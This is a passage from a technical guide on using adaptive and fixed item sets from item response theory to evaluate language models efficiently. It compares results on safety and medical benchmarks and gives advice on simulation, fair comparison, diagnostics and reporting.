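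| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

For every benchmark except SafetyBench, the table includes the test length at which the adaptive method first reached 0.90. At these lengths, the adaptive method beat the random set by 0.10 on average, and the optimised fixed set beat it by 0.07. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from choosing good items, and a quarter came from adapting. Even that share may overstate the value of adapting, because the lengths were chosen based on when the adaptive method did well. On AIR-Bench, the fixed set had caught up with the adaptive method by 38 items.

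On SafetyBench, adaptive and optimised selection did worse than random selection. Random sets reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive and optimised sets were still at 0.82 with more than 3,000. Calibration is a likely cause, because only 29 models had answered SafetyBench and ten were held out, leaving 19 to estimate the properties of 11,435 items. A fixed set spread over four levels of difficulty did better than the adaptive set, reaching 0.84 with 68 items and 0.91 with more than 3,000. The number of calibration models can't be the whole explanation, though, because the adaptive test did well on WMDP, which had just as few.

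The results only partly supported the paper's prediction that adaptive selection helps most when a benchmark's items differ greatly in discrimination. Items in SimpleSafetyTests vary the least in discrimination among the six benchmarks, but selection still gave a large gain over random sets. On HarmBench, where discrimination varies more, selection gave no gain.

### A medical item bank

Zheng and colleagues gave 38 language models an adaptive test that used an average of 37 of the 2,815 items in their medical bank, and compared it with random sets of the same length. The root-mean-square error relative to the full bank was 0.150 for the adaptive estimates and 0.174 for the random ones.

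This understates the advantage over a single random test, because Zheng and colleagues averaged the random estimates over 100 repetitions. Averaging removes most of the random variation and leaves mainly the pull of the prior towards average ability. In their simulation, which gives a cleaner comparison, the error with 50 items was 0.398 for adaptive selection and 0.506 for random selection. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 items and the random one 89. The gain is moderate, probably because the items in the bank differ little. Their difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.20, and nearly all their discriminations are close to 1.

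The results for real models look too good for a test of this precision. The adaptive test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3, yet its typical error was half that, and it put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. Twelve pairs of neighbouring models differ by 0.01 or less on the full bank, so a test with this standard error would order each pair correctly only about half the time, and all twelve less than once in 4,000 attempts. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the perfect agreement, and someone should check it before relying on the result.

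They also compared the adaptive estimates for 34 of the models with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions, which do not depend on the item bank. The correlation was about 0.83, which suggests that the test measures medical knowledge and not just skill at multiple-choice questions. They do not say whether random sets would have predicted those scores equally well.

### How small a test can be

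High average correlations can hide many wrong comparisons between similar models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) asked how far apart two models must be on a full benchmark before a very small fixed set reliably ranks them correctly. With 10 items, none of the selection methods they tried could consistently rank models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ranking similar models often took as many as 250 items, and at that size random selection was competitive with the other methods.

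A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose two models each solve about half the items, and their answers to the same items have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 10 random items, 8 with 40, and 3 with 250.

Adaptive selection reduces this error but does not remove it. Suppose two models both score near 50% on a benchmark whose items are all about equally hard, and each model gets 40 perfectly matched items that discriminate twice as well as the benchmark's average item. The estimated difference between the models still has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the test could not reliably detect a true gap of 3.5 points, even if the item response model were exactly right.

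## Deciding which method to use for a given item bank

The best method depends on the details of the item bank. She and Lin compared several ways of estimating their agent's pass rate from 100 of its 519 questions. An adaptive test that assumed a single ability had an average error of 2.92 percentage points, hardly better than the 2.94 from random questions. A fixed set spread evenly over the range of difficulty had an error of 2.65, and an adaptive test that estimated several abilities had the smallest error, 1.97. With only 50 questions, the single-ability adaptive test had an error of 6.46 points, much worse than the 4.41 from random selection.

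An evaluator can make a similar comparison for their own bank before running the test. Thompson and Weiss (2011), in *A Framework for the Development of Computerized Adaptive Tests*, recommend simulating an adaptive test before using it. They warn that if developers choose the settings without evidence, scores may be less accurate than claimed.

### Simulating the test

The first comparison assumes that the item response model and the prior are right:

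1. Draw about 1,000 capability vectors from the prior. Each one is a simulated model.
2. For every simulated model and every item, calculate the probability of a right answer and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The answer is right if the number is below the probability.
3. Run each method on this table of answers, up to the planned budget.
4. For each capability, average the squared difference between the final estimate and the true value.

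The evaluator should compare at least a random set stratified by subject, an optimised set improved by swaps, greedy selection, and greedy selection after a fixed start of perhaps six items. The random set should be redrawn for each simulated model, so that the result does not depend on one lucky draw. Trying many selection criteria is less important, since Thompson and Weiss report that the differences are often insignificant in practice. *Computerized Adaptive Testing with mirtCAT* is a tutorial on running such simulations in R.

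Small coding errors can change the results completely, so *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) advises including cases with known answers. For example, if all items in a bank are identical, every method should have the same error apart from random variation. The average posterior variance should also match the average squared error for each method.

The evaluator should look at each capability separately. Suppose the simulation gives these posterior errors (the figures are invented):

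| Method | Reasoning | Coding | Recall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified random set | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Optimised fixed set | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Greedy after a fixed start | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Greedy selection is the most accurate method for reasoning and coding, but it measures recall no better than random selection. This may be because the criterion gives no weight to a nuisance ability, like formatting in the earlier forty-item example. That would also explain why a fixed start helps.

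### How many simulated models are enough

Every method should face the same simulated models and the same table of answers. The evaluator can then calculate the difference in squared error between two methods for each simulated model and average these differences. To detect a true average difference d when the individual differences have a standard deviation s, the number of simulated models needed is about

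n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With d = 0.01 and s = 0.1, n = 7.84 × 100 = 784.

The value of s, the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods' squared errors, depends on how similar their tests are. If a capability has a posterior variance of 0.1, its squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across simulated models. When the two methods' squared errors have a correlation of 0.75, s is 0.1. When they are uncorrelated, as they nearly are for tests with few items in common, s is 0.2 and the evaluator needs 3,136 simulated models. A trial run with 100 simulated models gives a rough estimate of s.

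If the item response model and prior are right, the evaluator can simulate far fewer models by comparing posterior variances instead of squared errors, because the variances fluctuate much less. If the differences between variances had a standard deviation of 0.02, 32 simulated models would be enough. This shortcut requires an accurately calculated posterior, and it does not work in the later comparisons, where the item properties may be wrong.

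The evaluator should also report the remaining random error. *Using simulation studies* reviewed 100 simulation studies in a medical statistics journal and found that 93 did not mention this error. Only four of the 87 studies that gave their number of repetitions justified that number.

### Repeating the comparison with real models

The second comparison uses recorded answers from real models. The evaluator leaves some models out of calibration, runs each method on their answers, and predicts their success on items that no method was allowed to choose, as Krumdick and colleagues did. A test of several capabilities needs a separate group of these items for each capability.

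Success rates on the reserved items contain random error, with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points for 100 items. On average, this adds the same amount to every method's squared error, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one method's squared error from another's. With absolute errors, it instead makes the methods look more alike.

The models left out should resemble the ones the evaluator will test. She and Lin calibrated on the first 28 days of runs and tested on the next 24. An evaluator can similarly split models by release date, which also shows how well item properties estimated from older models work for newer ones.

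If the table of recorded answers has gaps, the evaluator can fill them with hybrid simulation. IACAT's *Research Strategies in CAT* describes this as estimating each test-taker's ability from the available answers, then using the item response model to generate the rest. But generated answers fit the model perfectly, so too many of them would hide the errors this comparison is meant to find. In an example from Thompson and Weiss, each person has answered 150 of 540 items, so 72% of the answers would be generated. At a minimum, the evaluator should use only real answers for the reserved items.

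With 65 real models instead of 784 simulated ones, the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect is about 3.5 times as large. Repeating the split many times helps less than it seems to, because every split uses the same 65 models. The evaluator can therefore use this comparison to spot a method that fails badly, but can rarely tell which of two good methods is better.

### Repeating it with wrong item properties

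The third comparison uses simulated models again but gives the methods incorrect item properties. Lee and Li leave calibration error to future work, so their optimality results do not replace this comparison.

The most realistic approach is to simulate the calibration as well. If the real bank was calibrated on 65 models, the evaluator simulates the answers of 65 models, fits the item response model again, and uses the new estimates to choose and score items under every method. The evaluator still uses the original values to generate the answers of the models being tested. Repeating this about 20 times shows how much the result depends on one particular set of estimation errors.

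A simpler approach is to generate the answers from the original item properties and give the methods copies with random errors added. The items that look best will then tend to be overrated, as in a real bank. If the evaluator instead adds the errors to the values that generate the answers, the errors will be unrelated to the choice of items, and the simulation will miss this problem.

Other errors are worth testing too, such as a 3% chance of failing any item because of formatting, or a source whose items are all harder than calibration suggested. Errors can also interact, so *Using simulation studies* recommends testing combinations where possible. For example, combining three sizes of calibration error with two priors and two budgets gives 12 conditions.

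The three comparisons together help explain why greedy selection does badly. If it does worse than the optimised set even in the first comparison, where all the assumptions are correct, the cause is poor planning, and a fixed start or replanning may correct it. If it does better in that comparison but worse with real models or wrong item properties, more planning is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should improve the calibration or choose a method that depends on it less.

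### What makes the comparison fair

Methods need to be compared using the same estimator, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of choosing items with the effect of scoring them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that, with 78 items from WMDP, adaptive selection had a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. Random sets had a correlation of 0.86 when scored by percentage and 0.80 when scored with the item response model. Only the 0.10 difference between adaptive selection and random sets scored with the item response model isolates the choice of items. The 0.04 difference from random sets scored by percentage measures how much the whole adaptive procedure improves on a simple percentage.

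She and Lin's main comparison mixes the effect of question selection with the effect of scoring. They scored random sets by raw pass rate, but for adaptive tests they used the item response model to predict the results of the questions they had not run.

The methods should also be compared using the same prior, because a prior reduces the error of a short test however the evaluator chooses the items. Each method should have the same budget of whichever resource is scarce, such as items, tokens or hours. If the evaluator hasn't calibrated the bank yet, the calibration counts towards the budget of every method that needs it.

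The true values must not come from the item response model that chose the items, except in simulations where the evaluator sets them. They also should not include the tested items. In She and Lin's study, the true pass rate covers all 519 questions, so a test of 400 leaves only 119 results to predict. Every method in their main comparison that used 400 questions had an error below 0.7 points.

Finally, the evaluator should build the fixed set as carefully as the adaptive test, since weak fixed sets have made adaptive tests look better in published studies. The evaluator must not use the same models to build the set and to judge the methods.

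### Signs of trouble during a test

The simulations also give a standard for judging the real test. For example, if models needed 47 items on average to reach the target precision in the simulations, Thompson and Weiss advise checking whether the same is true in practice.

**One capability's variance stays high.** The evaluator can compare the variance with its range in the simulations at the same test length. If it is unusually high, they should calculate how much the unused items could still lower it. If useful items remain, they can give more weight to the capability and to any nuisance ability that affects it. If none remain, more testing will not help, and the evaluator should report the large error and add suitable items to the bank. Useful items often run out when even the hardest ones are too easy for the model.

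**A few items appear in nearly every test.** If 40-item tests used a bank of 500 evenly, each item would be given to 8% of models. Some concentration is normal. For example, all models with the same prior get the same first item. But if the same 30 items make up most of every test, the results depend heavily on 30 estimated discriminations. The evaluator should check these estimates on models that were not used for calibration, and can choose at random among the best few items at each step to spread use across more items. If the estimates are accurate for those models, a fixed set containing the 30 items would probably do almost as well as adaptive selection and be easier to run.

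**Answers are less predictable than the item response model implies.** Well-matched items hardly reveal this problem, because right and wrong answers are equally surprising when the predicted success rate is 50%. Starting with a fixed set of items or including some random ones can provide the predictions further from 50% that the evaluator needs. Among 200 answers with a predicted success rate of 90%, about 20 should be wrong, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If 35 are wrong, the evaluator should look for grading or formatting errors and for groups of failures from one source. Until they find the cause or recalibrate the bank, it is safer to report the percentage correct on random items.

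**The estimate changes with the first item.** If an earlier model has answered the whole bank, the evaluator can check for this by replaying that model's test from several different first items, without running the model again. Some variation is normal. Two estimates from mostly different items, each with a standard error of 0.3, could easily differ by 0.4. Larger differences in many models suggest that early answers have too much influence on which items are chosen later. Using more fixed items at the start helps, as does averaging over the whole posterior when choosing items.

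### What to disclose

Thompson and Weiss divide an adaptive test into five components, which also provide a good structure for a report:

- **Item bank:** the number and sources of the items, the models used for calibration and their dates, and the uncertainty of the item properties.
- **Starting point:** the prior and any fixed starting items.
- **Item selection:** the criterion, the weight of every capability and nuisance ability, and any limits or random choices.
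- **Scoring:** the item response model, the estimator, and a standard error for each capability.
- **Stopping:** the rule, and the number of items and tokens that each model used.

The report should also list the items each model received, in order, with the answers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* points out that different test paths make models harder to compare directly and results harder to reproduce. Readers can better judge how serious this is if they know how many items two models had in common. The report should include the simulation results too, even for the methods the evaluator rejected.

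Publishing the questions could contaminate the bank. An evaluator can instead publish each item's number, estimated properties and right-or-wrong results, which are enough for others to recalculate the scores. She and Lin describe their methods fully but don't release the questions or the individual results, so outsiders can try the methods on other data but can't check the reported errors.

### Matching the method to the conditions

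Practical needs can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. With 200 questions, She and Lin's best adaptive test had an error of 1.03 points, compared with 1.40 for the fixed set spread across difficulty levels. They still deployed fixed sets, because their system runs questions in parallel and identical questions let developers compare versions of the agent question by question.

Their fixed set also needed little calibration. A version based on 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as that of the version based on four weeks. On five other families of agents, the original set had an error of 1.47 points without recalibration, compared with 1.86 for random questions. She and Lin did not test whether the adaptive method transferred equally well. They recommend recalibrating after major changes to the agent and occasionally running the full benchmark as a check.

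For a single evaluation or a small benchmark, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking* advises running every item, since calibration may take more effort than it saves. In other cases, the table below can help the evaluator choose which methods to simulate first. The evaluator should usually give poor calibration the most weight, because it affects both optimised and adaptive tests. The first row matters most for fixed sets concentrated at one level of difficulty. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes such sets as much less precise for people far from that level.

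| Condition | Favours a fixed test set | Favours an adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the model's level | Small, as with a minor update of a tested model | Large, but within the range of the calibration models |
| Spread of item difficulty | Narrow | Wide, with good items at every level |
| Nuisance abilities | Strong and without weight in the criterion: use an optimised set | Weak, or measured by a fixed start and given some weight |
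| Quality of calibration | Few or dissimilar models: use a stratified random set | Many varied models, with discriminations confirmed on separate ones |
| Need for identical items | Developers compare models item by item | Only the capability estimates matter |
| Time per item | Long, with all items run in parallel | Short, or long with items run in a few rounds |
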